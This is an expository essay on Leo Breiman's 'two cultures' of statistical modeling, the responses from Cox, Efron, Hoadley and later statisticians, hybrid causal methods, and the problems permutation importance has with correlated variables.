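Only x₈ appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is 22 times as large in the last as in the first. Breiman called the equations "possible pictures" and named no data set, so they illustrate the effect without showing how common it is. The 1996 paper on instability that he cited here simulates regressions with 30 variables but does not count how many come within 1% of the best. His claim is still plausible given the number of candidates. If only one equation in 10,000 came that close, there would be about 14.

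His other examples came from his own experiments. In one, his decision trees were unstable when he removed 2–3% of the training cases. In another, he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random starting weights. Training ended in 32 distinct minima, sets of weights that no small change would improve. Their test errors were about equal, and Breiman wrote that each gave a different picture. He did not explain how he told the minima apart. This matters a little because two minima that differ only by an exchange of hidden units, along with their weights, compute the same function.

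Breiman saw the same danger in medical statistics, where researchers often cut a regression from, say, 15 variables to 4. There are 1,365 ways to choose the four, and a slight change in the data can lead to a different set and a different conclusion about which variables matter.

Breiman used "Occam", after the principle that simpler explanations are better, to name a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. He noted that forests had lower error rates than single trees, and he cited the Statlog project, which had compared 18 classifiers. His forest ranked first on all four Statlog data sets that had separate test sets, while the next best method had an average rank of 7.3. He advised analysts to find the most accurate model first and then try to understand it, because the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information". *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*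 (2025) uses the Rashomon effect to argue that accurate models need not be complicated.

"Bellman" referred to Richard Bellman's phrase "the curse of dimensionality". Statisticians usually reduced the number of variables before fitting a model, but Breiman argued that extra variables could help because each might add a little information. One of his examples was the support vector machine, developed by Vladimir Vapnik. It separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest cases, which are the support vectors. If no flat boundary separates the classes, the analyst adds squares, cubes and products of the inputs until one does. With 30 inputs, products up to the fourth degree give more than 40,000 features. Vapnik proved a bound for the case where a separating boundary exists:

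expected error on new cases ≤ (expected number of support vectors)/(N − 1),

where N is the number of training cases and the expectations are over training sets. With 1,001 cases and an average of 50 support vectors, the expected error is at most 5%, however many features there are. On handwritten zip codes, a support vector machine had an error rate of 4.1%, against 6.2% for a standard random forest.

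David Cox of Oxford, another commenter, was wary of such perfect separation. Statisticians knew from logistic regression that it often occurs with many variables, and they regarded the resulting boundary as unstable. Cox suspected that cross-validation could give a "misleading illusion of stability" here, but accepted that this would depend on the application.

### Multiplicity among algorithmic models

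Breiman used multiplicity mainly as an argument against data models. Two statisticians may fit different models to the same data, and both models may pass the usual tests yet give different accounts of nature. These tests only accept or reject a model, so they cannot rank the two. Breiman complained that medical journals had adopted logistic regression and the Cox model (David Cox's method for analyzing survival times) as their standards without considering whether other models that fit equally well would lead to different conclusions.

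The argument applies equally to anyone who reads an algorithmic model as an account of nature. Decision trees and neural networks were the two examples of algorithmic models in Breiman's diagram of the cultures, and both were part of his evidence for the Rashomon effect. Test error has an advantage over a pass-or-fail check because it can eliminate models that predict clearly worse. But it cannot be used to choose among the three regressions or the 32 networks, because their errors are about equal. Multiplicity is much less of a problem for someone who only wants predictions for similar cases, but Breiman also wanted information.

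D'Amour thinks the problem is worse for flexible models, which can predict better without copying more of nature's inner workings. Image-recognition networks, for example, became more accurate while often relying on features that people cannot see or would treat as secondary, such as texture. D'Amour also doubts that averaging, Breiman's partial remedy, addresses the main difficulty, since averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer. In the town where every flat has both a lift and a balcony or neither, averaging the two rent models assigns 50 euros to each feature. The average predicts every rent in town as well as either model does, but it is wrong about both features if tenants pay only for lifts. Breiman called averaging "one possible fix" and wrote that the problem needed serious attention.

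### Cox on questions and changed conditions

Cox thought Breiman's description of mainstream statistics was partly a caricature, but true enough to be useful. He wrote that Breiman started with the data, whereas Cox preferred to start with "an issue, a question or a scientific hypothesis". Breiman agreed with Cox's starting points and added only the prediction of future events. He said he had never worked on a project that began with a pile of data and no objective.

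Cox and Breiman differed more over problems in the data. Cox found it hard to see how analysts could deal with measurement errors, missing values or a biased selection of cases without some probability model. Breiman did not answer this directly, but he described his work on the 1990 US census. After studying thousands of pages of evaluation documents, he had concluded that the proposed adjustments to the count were largely the result of bad data, and he wrote that no amount of statistical modeling could have settled the matter. His example shows how errors can be found without a model, but not how to correct for them. *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures* (2021) extends Cox's concern to algorithmic modelers. Analysts who take the data as given can either fit ever more complex models to whatever is available or wait for better data, and neither option is satisfactory.

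Cox also objected to judging models mainly by how well they predict. Held-out error measures prediction under the conditions that produced the data, but people often need predictions for different conditions. His examples were predicting the course of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in Britain and the effect on US cancer rates of using 10% fewer medical X-rays. He accepted that a purely empirical method could be better for short-term economic forecasts or real-time flood warnings. But he argued that the further conditions move from those in the data, the more a forecaster needs some understanding of the underlying process and evidence from other sources.

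Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and replied, "I agree." In such cases he would build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. This was a substantial concession, because test-set accuracy then cannot be the main criterion for some important policy questions. Kass goes further and calls it "staggeringly strange" to assume, in most scientific settings, that new cases will be statistically equivalent to the test data. Scientists put more trust in results that hold across different experiments, instruments and sometimes species.

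Cox wanted a model to connect with background knowledge and earlier work, give some indication of the process that generated the data, have parameters with a clear meaning in the subject, allow a realistic assessment of precision, and fit adequately. These criteria could help an analyst choose between two models that predict equally well, but only when background knowledge favors one. Cox found Breiman "rather defeatist" about describing underlying processes and pointed to biological hypotheses that had led to important progress even though they later proved false. Breiman conceded that simple models can give a qualitative understanding of a complex problem and suggest what data to collect next.

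Breiman went too far when he accused Cox of defending data models "to the exclusion of other approaches". Cox had written that it would be an impoverished view of statistics to exclude work like Breiman's just because it had no explicit basis in probability. Breiman had a better point about a book by Cox and Nanny Wermuth. One of its examples used linear regressions with seven explanatory variables to study glucose control in 68 diabetes patients. The model explained 34% of the variance, and Cox and Wermuth checked residual plots but did not estimate predictive accuracy. Breiman tried to get one of the book's data sets to analyze himself, but could not obtain it in time. He admitted that it was unfair to judge Cox by one small illustration.

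Cox and Breiman also disagreed about what counted as mainstream statistics. Cox said that journal articles mostly use data to illustrate techniques, so they do not show how careful statisticians work on a real problem. He accepted that many analyses done by nonstatisticians or under time pressure look much as Breiman described. Breiman replied that people who run standard software packages outnumber careful statisticians by at least 100 to 1. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence for his original complaint, which was about the statistical profession and its leading journals.

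### Efron on prediction and black boxes

Efron, who invented the bootstrap, wrote that the paper looked, at both first and second glance, like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He thought prediction alone was only occasionally enough. The post office, for example, needs only a program that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Efron thought the whole point of science was to open black boxes, understand their insides and build better ones.

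Breiman replied that science evolves from the simple to the complex. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's equations, but physicists accept it and extract what information they can. The analogy is not very convincing, because general relativity consists of physical principles that physicists can use to predict what will happen in situations nobody has observed. A forest of 100 trees provides nothing comparable, and Breiman had just agreed with Cox that predictions for new conditions require some understanding of the process.

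Breiman added that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it identifies as important. This is a sensible reason to distrust a model that barely improves on a trivial guess, but it doesn't help to choose between equally accurate models, the problem he had himself raised under the name Rashomon. When Efron asked in what sense a variable is "important", Breiman admitted that the idea did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition.

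Efron had described methods with "sometimes more knobs than data points", which suggests that by knobs he meant the numbers a program estimates from the data. Breiman instead counted the settings to adjust, and answered that random forests have only one and support vector machines one or two. A forest with one setting still contains thousands of estimated split points.

Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones. Researchers can unintentionally choose favorable examples or put more effort into tuning the exciting new method than the old one, and complicated methods are harder to criticize. Breiman said that he had been very skeptical of neural networks until 1992, when he attended the machine-learning conference NIPS and saw them solve many difficult prediction problems. He wanted concrete proof that a method worked better. Test sets can provide such proof, but they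 don't remove the risk Efron described, because researchers still choose which data sets to report and how hard to tune each method.

### Hoadley on credit scoring

Bruce Hoadley worked for Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company, and largely agreed with Breiman. He described how its engineers had practiced algorithmic modeling since the 1960s. In a simplified example, they started with 24 inputs, a customer's monthly bills and payments over the past year, and wanted to predict whether the customer would avoid serious delinquency for the next six months. They computed thousands of characteristics from these inputs, such as how often a payment had recently been more than two months late, and kept about 100. They cut each characteristic into about 10 intervals and divided the customers into about 10 segments, which gave some 10,000 features. The weights were chosen to maximize a quantity called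 divergence,

2(m₁ − m₀)²/(v₁ + v₀),

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the scores of customers who avoided delinquency, and m₀ and v₀ those of customers who did not. Nobody at the company claimed that the formula was correct, only that it worked on the test sample.

Hoadley had seen the Rashomon effect in his own work. He fitted logistic regressions with up to 36 characteristics, where a typical scorecard has about 15, and all the models with 27 to 36 did equally well on the test sample. He chose the one with 27, which had 162 weights, and called it the Fat Scorecard. Only one weight was statistically significant at the 5% level, although chance would produce about eight if none of them mattered. The model was useless by textbook standards, but it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and it beat a thinner scorecard on the original test sample and on samples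 taken one, two and three years later. Since logistic regression is a standard data model, the case suggests that the two cultures differ more in how they use and judge a model than in its formula.

Hoadley denied that simplicity and accuracy conflict. Fair, Isaac's clients insisted on models they could understand, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a scorecard before anyone could use it. Hoadley proposed what he jokingly called the Ping-Pong theorem. If Fair, Isaac revealed its best result, Breiman could beat it with a random forest, but if Breiman then revealed his, the company could beat it with an interpretable scorecard. Breiman called the company's method an exception and said that interpretability was a secondary goal "that can be finessed". He described a money-management firm that predicted stock prices with large neural networks, fitted simple trees to the networks'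 inputs and outputs, and showed the trees to its clients to keep them happy. Neither man gave error rates to support his side. Breiman's anecdote also doesn't answer Hoadley's point about regulators, who need to approve the model that makes the decisions, not a simplified copy.

Breiman also accepted Hoadley's warning that a model may do well on a test sample but worse later because conditions change. He proposed refitting the model with data from the new conditions. A lender can do this, and Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. Refitting does not help with Cox's question about X-rays, where the decision has to be made before the new data are available.

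Hoadley's last objection concerned the information that Breiman hoped to get from black boxes. If a variable x₁ is important in an accurate model, then by the Ping-Pong theorem somebody could build an equally accurate model from other inputs, without x₁. The theorem was a joke based on experience, and it would fail if x₁ contained information that no other input could replace. But where it holds, a variable's importance depends on the model. Breiman did not mention this objection in his rejoinder to Hoadley.

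### Parzen on many cultures

Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M University strongly supported Breiman's call for reform. He also named correlated inputs as a cause of multiplicity and suggested that analysts routinely test whether their inputs are independent. Analysts can use such a test to detect correlated inputs, but not to determine which of two correlated inputs affects the outcome.

Parzen thought statistics had many cultures rather than Breiman's two, including his own work on quantiles, the values below which given shares of the data fall. Breiman said he liked his division because it was clear-cut and depended only on whether an analyst models the inside of the box. He put Bayesian statisticians, who combine prior assumptions with data, among the data modelers. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* calls his dismissal of Bayesian methods a misunderstanding, because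 Bayesian inference can also be seen as regularized prediction, in which the prior restrains the fit much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

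## How statisticians revised the two-culture division, from 2010

Breiman sorted analysts by whether they assume a model of how the data arose. Later statisticians accepted much of his criticism, but many preferred to sort analyses by purpose, and some combined both kinds of model in one analysis.

### Explaining and predicting as separate goals

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) defines explanatory modeling as using statistical models to test causal theories, and predictive modeling as using any method to predict new observations. Explanatory modelers choose variables for their role in the theory, while predictive modelers need variables that are associated with the outcome and available when the prediction is made. For example, the characteristics of the barrel may help explain a wine's quality, but they can't be used in a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine.

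The two goals can call for different models even when the analyst knows the correct one. With squared error, the expected error on a new case is

noise variance + bias² + estimation variance.

Bias comes from using the wrong formula, and estimation variance comes from fitting the formula to a limited sample. Explanatory modelers mainly try to reduce the bias, while predictive modelers try to reduce the sum of the two.

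Suppose rent depends on floor area, plus 20 euros for a balcony, plus noise with a standard deviation of 60 euros. An analyst has data on 20 flats, ten of which have a balcony and are no larger on average than the others. For new flats with the same mix of areas and balconies, the expected errors are as follows.

| | Correct model (area and balcony) | Area only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 3,600 | 3,600 |
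| Squared bias | 0 | 100 |
| Estimation variance | 540 | 360 |
| Expected squared error | 4,140 | 4,060 |

The wrong model predicts slightly better, because estimating the balcony's effect from 20 noisy rents adds more error than ignoring it. With more than 36 flats, the correct model predicts better. If area and balconies had a correlation of 0.8, this would take more than 100 flats, because area would account for part of the balcony's effect. In general, according to Shmueli, leaving out a real cause can improve predictions when the noise is large, the effect is small, the inputs are highly correlated or the sample is small.

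This is a counterexample to Breiman's claim that more accurate prediction goes with more reliable information about nature, but a limited one, because the difference in accuracy is small and more data would reverse it.

Shmueli shared Breiman's concern that researchers neglected prediction. Among 1,072 articles in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, Shmueli and Otto Koppius found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, and only seven had modeled or tested prediction properly. Shmueli wanted researchers to report both how well a model explains and how well it predicts. If a theory-based model predicts much worse than a black box, the theory probably leaves something out.

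### Contests with a hidden test set

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), Donoho agreed that statisticians should learn from the predictive culture, but thought Breiman had missed the main reason for its success. He credited what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework, in which an organizer publishes a training set, competitors submit prediction rules, and a referee automatically scores them on a test set competitors never see.

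Machine translation was an early case. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs judged the field susceptible to "glamor and deceit", and his criticism nearly ended American research on it for decades. A team at IBM revived the work using Canadian government documents in English and French. By the late 1980s the US defense research agency DARPA had adopted contests for machine translation, with a government standards institute keeping the test data. In Liberman's experience, error rates in such contests fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a limit set by the task and the data.

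Efron warned in 2001 that researchers may tune an exciting new method harder than an old one. Contests partly address this problem because every method can have its own advocates. Donoho also observes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used contests systematically. That doesn't prove the contests caused the success, because contests are easiest to run where data are plentiful and a computer can score the answers.

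### A forest without its most important genes

Nearly two decades after his first comment, Efron wrote that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about the rise of prediction algorithms. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) distinguishes three tasks: predicting new cases, estimating the underlying relationship, and deciding which individual variables matter (attribution).

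Efron's main example uses the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. He trained a random forest on half the men, and it misclassified one of the other 51. Over 100 random splits, the average error rate was about 3.7%. The first forest used 348 genes. Efron removed the most important ones, grew a new forest from the rest, and repeated this, removing more genes each time.

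| Genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 51 men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last forest in the table used 364 genes, none of which had appeared in the first. When Efron removed those as well, the next forest still made only one error. With 51 test cases, the differences between zero and three errors may well be chance, but there is no sign of a steady decline in accuracy. Hoadley had objected in 2001 that somebody could probably match an accurate model without using its most important variable. In Efron's example, this was true of 712 variables at once. A biologist who concluded that the first forest's genes were the ones that matter in prostate cancer could have made an equally good case for a list with no gene in common.

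Efron's explanation is that many genes are weakly related to the disease, and many different combinations of them predict it well. He also analyzed a simplified gene study mathematically and found that if the number of irrelevant genes grows a hundredfold, accurate prediction requires about ten times as many relevant genes, but effective attribution requires a hundred times as many. For attribution in the prostate data, he tested each gene separately and adjusted for the number of tests. This left 29 genes with an estimated chance of 20% or less of being unrelated to the disease.

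The forest's accuracy depended on how Efron chose the test set. When he trained it on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it made 12 errors instead of one. He suspects that the study enrolled the men in ID order and that its methods changed slightly over time. If so, some of the weak predictors may have worked only for men measured around the same time. A random split hides this problem, a small-scale version of Cox's concern about prediction under changed conditions.

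### The 2021 anniversary issue

In 2021 the journal *Observational Studies* reprinted Breiman's paper with new comments. Many commenters agreed with him about the value of prediction. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper*, titled their first section "Breiman was right". He and Wang (2021), in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*, searched a leading statistics journal for the phrase "prediction error" and found it in 16 articles from 1998–2000 and 86 from 2018–2020. The number of articles containing "logistic regression" rose only from 79 to 138. These counts suggest that prediction gained ground, though they don't measure statisticians' convictions. Teaching changed more slowly. Horton, in *Breiman's two cultures* (2019), wrote that standard introductory and applied regression courses rarely if ever included algorithmic models.

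Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, consider it too simple to say that "Breiman won." They argue that he confused data models with models that have a fixed formula. A model in which an outcome equals an unknown function of the inputs plus noise is already a data model, and a random forest can estimate that function. Statisticians have since proved that, for forests grown on random subsamples of the data, the prediction for a given case approximately follows a normal distribution across repeated samples, so an analyst can attach a margin of error to it. Without further conditions, this margin describes how much the prediction would vary with new data, not how far it is from the truth.

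Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020) had taken the opposite view in *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled*, that the division had grown steadily, especially since the arrival of deep learning, but they proposed a framework to combine the two sides.

Other commenters objected to the division itself. Eloyan separates algorithmic modelers into those who build interpretable algorithms and those who build complex ones. Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, instead distinguish three kinds of reasoning: from a study's design, such as a randomized trial; from an assumed model; and from outcomes. They think Breiman was describing the third kind without fully realizing it. Qingyuan Zhao (2021), in *Returning to its roots*, finds the old boundary very blurry and sees a deeper difference between analysts who start with a data set and those who start with a problem. At a statistics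 clinic in Cambridge, Zhao often met researchers who wanted help fitting a model a supervisor had chosen. They rarely wanted a better one, usually because it had no ready-made software.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, had made a more basic objection in a 2020 blog post, *Causally Colored Reflections*. He argues that both of Breiman's cultures only describe associations. An analyst needs experimental data or causal assumptions to say what would happen if somebody changed an input, however accurate the predictions are. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, add that using a black-box model does not stop people from mistaking associations for causes. In a model that predicts fires from smoke, smoke may have a high importance score, but clearing the smoke will not put out the fire. People can misinterpret a regression coefficient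 in the same way.

Andrew Gelman agreed with Breiman about flexible predictive methods but not about Bayesian ones. Breiman had written in 1997 that in all his consulting he had never come across a Bayesian analysis of real data. Gelman replied in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* that Bayesian methods already had many successes in fields such as psychometrics, political science and toxicology, and that Breiman had not seriously looked for them.

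Gelman's more important point is that a Bayesian need not believe the fitted model. Linear regression shows why. Suppose the prior treats each coefficient bⱼ as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ². The most probable coefficients, given the data, are those that minimize

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) Σ bⱼ²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for case i. This is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². An analyst can choose τ² by cross-validation, simply because it predicts well, without claiming that nature drew the coefficients from a normal distribution. Gelman still wants analysts to check where the model fails and improve it. His argument undermines Breiman's decision to count all Bayesians as data modelers, but a Bayesian who reads the coefficients as facts about nature remains open to Breiman's criticism.

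Gelman also divides analysts differently. One group builds a complex model to capture as much of the data as it can. The other accepts that every model is wrong and aims for one interpretable quantity, such as an average treatment effect, that is robust to the model's errors. He places both of Breiman's cultures in the first group.

### Flexible predictors inside a causal estimate

Hybrid methods estimate one such quantity but use complex predictors to do it. They go by names such as double machine learning and targeted learning. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a lift adds to the rent, and has data on each flat's background variables, such as its area, age and neighborhood. One version works as follows:

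1. Define the quantity before choosing a model. Here it is the average difference between the rents that the flats would fetch with a lift and without one.
2. Split the flats at random into two halves.
3. On the first half, fit flexible predictors, such as random forests, for three things: the rent with a lift, μ₁; the rent without a lift, μ₀; and the probability π that a flat with a given background has a lift.
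4. For each flat in the second half, calculate μ₁ − μ₀. If the flat has a lift, add (actual rent − μ₁)/π. If it has none, subtract (actual rent − μ₀)/(1 − π).
5. Average the results, swap the two halves, repeat, and average the two estimates. The spread of the individual results gives a margin of error.

Suppose the forests predict a rent of 760 euros with a lift and 700 without, and an 80% chance of a lift. If the flat has a lift and rents for 800 euros, its result is 60 + 40/0.8 = 110. If it has no lift and rents for 710, its result is 60 − 10/0.2 = 10. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to the rarer kind of flat, because there are fewer of them to measure the forests' errors with.

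The correction removes most of the error that the forests would otherwise add to the estimate. Bonvini and colleagues show that the remaining bias is at most a constant times the typical error in π times the larger of the typical errors in μ₁ and μ₀. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of cases n grows, their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the usual rate for sampling error. For 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01. Predictors whose errors shrink more slowly than sampling error can therefore still produce a precise estimate. The split matters because a forest often fits its own training cases almost perfectly, so its errors on them would be too small to correct the estimate.

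Targeted maximum likelihood, a related method, adjusts the fitted outcome predictor until the average correction is zero. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation of vaccine effectiveness and immune correlates* (2026) applies it to vaccine studies with missing data.

Breiman objected that conclusions from a data model are about the model's mechanism. These methods answer that objection, at least for the formula, because the effect of the lift is no longer a coefficient in an assumed equation. They also make the Rashomon effect less troublesome. Two forests may rely on different background variables, but if both are accurate enough, their estimates of the effect will differ little compared with the sampling error.

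A causal estimate still requires the analyst to have measured every background variable that affects both whether a building has a lift and the rent. If buildings with lifts also have better views and nobody recorded the views, the estimate for lifts will include the value of the views. Recording the same variables for more flats will not reveal the mistake.

There must also be comparable flats with and without lifts. The invented university from the discussion of Breiman's salary example fails the equivalent condition. Everyone there with 10 papers is a woman, and everyone with none or 20 is a man, so the probability of being a woman, given the number of papers, is always 1 or 0. An analyst who checks these probabilities will find that no man and woman in the data have the same number of papers.

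Finally, the predictors must be accurate enough, which is hard with many background variables. In one standard theory, the smoothness of the outcome function and that of the probability function (roughly, how many times each can be differentiated) must add up to more than the number of background variables. Some other classes of function avoid this requirement. Breiman's preferred way of choosing a model also has limits here because, as Bonvini and colleagues explain, the settings that predict best do not always give the best causal estimate. Some more advanced versions need predictors that follow the data more closely than is best for prediction, and how much more closely is largely an unsolved problem.

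In 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* recommended replacing the preferred tools of both cultures. To understand how data arose, it suggested replacing linear data models with causal inference and measures of importance that do not depend on a particular model. For prediction, it suggested replacing black boxes with interpretable models. Pearl, by contrast, accepts an uninterpretable algorithm for prediction once a causal model guides the analysis. For the lift estimate, the accuracy of the predictive models matters more than their interpretability, but an interpretable model of which flats have lifts could help an analyst notice that an important background variable is missing.

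## Permutation importance and the trouble with correlated variables, from 2001

Breiman proposed permutation importance to find out which variables a random forest uses. It measures how much the error rises when one variable's values are shuffled. It became a standard tool, but statisticians still disagree about what it measures when variables are correlated.

### How the shuffling works

For a random forest that classifies cases, the procedure is as follows:

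1. Take one tree and its out-of-bag cases, which its bootstrap sample left out.
2. Run these cases down the tree and record the share it classifies correctly.
3. Shuffle the values of one variable among these cases, leave everything else alone, and run them down the tree again.
4. Subtract the new share from the old one. The result is zero if the tree never uses the variable.
5. Average the results over all the trees, then repeat the procedure for the other variables.

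For models without out-of-bag cases, analysts can shuffle a variable's values in a test set instead. Breiman reported the score as a percentage rise in error, and later work often uses a ratio called model reliance.

The score shows how much one particular fitted model relies on a variable. Suppose half the flats in the town have both a lift and a balcony, and the other half have neither. Shuffling the lift column gives half the flats a wrong value. In the model that adds 100 euros for a lift, the predictions for those flats change by 100 euros, so the average squared error rises by 5,000. Shuffling the balcony column changes nothing. In the equally accurate balcony model, the scores are reversed. All four scores are correct, but they don't show which feature tenants pay for.

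### The hepatitis study

Breiman's main example was a data set with 19 variables on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. He estimated error rates by holding out a random tenth of the patients 100 times.

| Method | Variables used | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | none | 20.6 |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7 |
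| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3 |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3 |
| Random forest | 12 | 14.3 |
| Random forest | 17 | 14.3 |

To find the important variables in the regression, Breiman first divided each coefficient by its standard error, as analysts usually do. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest, but a regression on those two alone predicted worse than assuming that everyone survives. In the forest, variables 12 and 17 had by far the highest permutation importance. The two are highly correlated, and a forest with both did no better than a forest with either one. Breiman concluded that either variable alone provided virtually all of the predictive power. That is a slight overstatement, since either one alone gives about three quarters of the full forest's improvement over the baseline.

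The forest's advantage came from the model rather than the shuffling. When Breiman computed permutation importance for the logistic regression, neither variable 12 nor variable 17 ranked in the top three. But a regression on variable 12 alone was more accurate than the regression on all 19 variables, and nearly as accurate as the forest on variable 12. Much of the full regression's trouble therefore probably came from estimating so many coefficients from 155 patients, rather than its formula.

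### How two surrogates hide each other

Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had analyzed the same patients and picked out variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples. None of Gregory's four variables appeared in more than 60% of the selections, so Diaconis and Efron concluded that his list could not be taken too seriously.

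Breiman thought this result was misleading for variable 12. Once a regression contains variable 12, adding 17 hardly improves it, and vice versa, so a selection procedure tends to keep only one of them. If it kept 12 in half the samples and 17 in the other half, each would look unreliable even though every selection contained one of them. Diaconis and Efron had printed the selections from ten samples, and seven included 12 or 17.

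Efron replied that, across all the samples, at least one of variables 12 and 17 appeared in 60%, while variable 19 appeared in 59%. The pair was therefore hardly more stable than a variable that the forest had not singled out. Breiman's explanation is correct, but it does not show that the pair mattered more than variable 19.

Efron asked what "important" means, and Breiman replied that a variable might be important if deleting it seriously harms prediction. He saw that this definition fails when two variables are surrogates for each other, because deleting either one does little harm but deleting both may do a lot. He preferred shuffling each variable's values because this detects both variables. Shuffling works when the forest uses both, but "important" then means only that the model uses the variable, even if another could replace it.

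### Does accuracy bring reliable information?

Breiman offered the hepatitis study as evidence that more accurate models give more reliable information about nature. A simulation by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, supports this claim. They generated 1,000 data sets of 120 cases, with a yes-or-no outcome and five inputs. One input was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Only the two-category input affected the outcome.

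When the probability of a "yes" was 40% in one category of the informative input and 60% in the other, a standard forest gave that input the highest permutation importance in only 41% of the data sets. With probabilities of 45% and 55%, it did so in 19%, no better than picking one of the five inputs at random. The useless inputs scored about zero on average, but the scores of those with many categories varied so much that one of them often came first by chance.

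One reason is that CART tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups. There is one way with two categories, seven with four and more than 500,000 with 20, so an input with many categories often produces a good-looking split by luck. Bootstrap sampling makes this worse because the repeated cases exaggerate chance patterns. Strobl and colleagues instead chose each split variable with a statistical test that allows for the number of categories, and grew each tree on 63% of the cases, drawn without repeats. In the 40%-to-60% setting, the right input now came first in 73% of the data sets, and the forest's error fell from 48.2% to 45.8%, because the useless splits had harmed both the importance scores and the predictions.

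Adding variables unrelated to the outcome can also improve a model's accuracy. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, simulated 100 cases with five real inputs and a very noisy outcome, and then added columns of random numbers. With about 25 such columns, bagged trees predicted better than the best random forest grown on the five real inputs. The trees split on some of the random columns, which restrains them much as the random choice of variables does in a forest.

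Adding columns of pure noise can improve a model's predictions when the signal is weak, which affects any test that calls variables important because a model predicts better with them. Mentch and Zhou applied one such test to batches of pure noise. It was designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time, but in the noisiest settings with many added columns it did so nearly 30% of the time. The rate stayed near 5% when they replaced the columns under test with fresh random ones instead of dropping them. When the signal was stronger, the extra columns made predictions worse. Breiman's claim is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for comparing a good model with a poor one, but it is not reliable for small differences in noisy data.

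### Credit for correlated variables

Correlation affects the scores even when all the inputs are of the same type. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated a linear outcome with 12 inputs. Four inputs, with coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, had correlations of 0.9 with one another. Four uncorrelated inputs had coefficients of the same sizes, and the remaining four had no effect. Permutation importance greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated inputs, including the one with a coefficient of zero.

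This happened for two reasons. At the top of a tree, an input that is merely correlated with an influential one can look almost as useful for splitting, so the trees use it. Shuffling an input also breaks both its link to the outcome and its links to the other inputs, and breaking either can raise the error. Strobl and colleagues illustrate the difference with hospitals. Those with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among equally ill patients. Complication rates therefore help predict deaths only if nobody has recorded how ill the patients were.

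They proposed shuffling a variable only among similar cases. For each tree, the program divides the cases into cells at the cutpoints the tree uses for the correlated variables, then shuffles within each cell. In the simulation, correlated and uncorrelated inputs with a coefficient of size 5 now had almost equal scores. The correlated inputs with coefficients of 2 and 0 still scored too high, but by much less. In real data on 310 amino-acid sequences, the highest-scoring variables stood out under both methods, and the changes were further down the list. For example, one property rose from 11th to 7th place.

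Whether the original scores are biased depends on what an analyst wants to know. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, point out that geneticists may welcome high scores for a whole group of correlated markers, because these can help locate the gene responsible. A 2014 letter, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, calls a high score for a variable with no effect of its own "not outright wrong", although it may surprise people used to regression coefficients. Shared information can also lower the scores. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023) cites Efron's prostate data, where so many combinations of genes predicted cancer that a gene could score low despite carrying useful information.

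### Predictions for impossible cases

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, made a more basic objection. If the inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the score then depends partly on what the model predicts for them. Similarly, shuffling the number of rooms in the flat data produces six-room flats of 25 m². The training data contain no such flats, so the model has not learned what they cost.

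Their simplest simulation shows how a useless variable gains importance this way. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. A forest of trees grown on 200 cases mostly ignored x₂ where there were data. But if a case with low values of both inputs is given a high x₂, there are no training cases nearby, so each tree assigns it to whichever endpoint extends into the empty region. That endpoint contains cases with low values of both inputs in some trees and high values of both in others. The average prediction therefore rises although x₁ has not changed, and the extra error counts toward the importance of x₂.

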